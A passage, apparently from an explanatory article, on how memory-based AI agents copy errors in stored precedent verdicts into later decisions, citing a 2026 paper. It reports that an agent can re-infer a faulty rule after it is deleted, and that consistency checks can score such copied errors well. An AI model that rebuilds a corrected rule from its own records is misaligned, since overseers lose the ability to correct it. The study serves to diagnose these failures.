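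To isolate the effect of the errors, the researchers retrieved the same examples but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The agent that stored everything fell further behind this error-free version as it completed more tasks. But a third agent, which detected attacks on computer networks, did about as well with everything stored (60.0%) as with fixed examples (60.3%).

Correcting the original mistake may not stop it from affecting later verdicts. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that after someone deletes a faulty rule from an agent's memory, the agent can infer it again from the remaining records of what it did under that rule. The paper's evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A shop that corrects a wrong denial should therefore review the later verdicts that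 relied on it. To find them, it has to record which precedents the model saw for each verdict.

Consistency tests can miss this kind of error and may even give it a good score. When shown approvable precedents wrongly marked as denied, DeepSeek approved only 5.6% of new requests. Two runs on the same request would therefore differ at most about 11% of the time on average (2 × 0.056 × 0.944), which is very consistent for borderline requests. Yet people would have approved about half of the requests they judged.

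A search for conflicting verdicts wouldn't expose the copied mistakes either, since they all agree. If a reviewer later correctly approved one of these requests, the search would flag that approval as the exception, and reversing it would be the smallest change that restored consistency.
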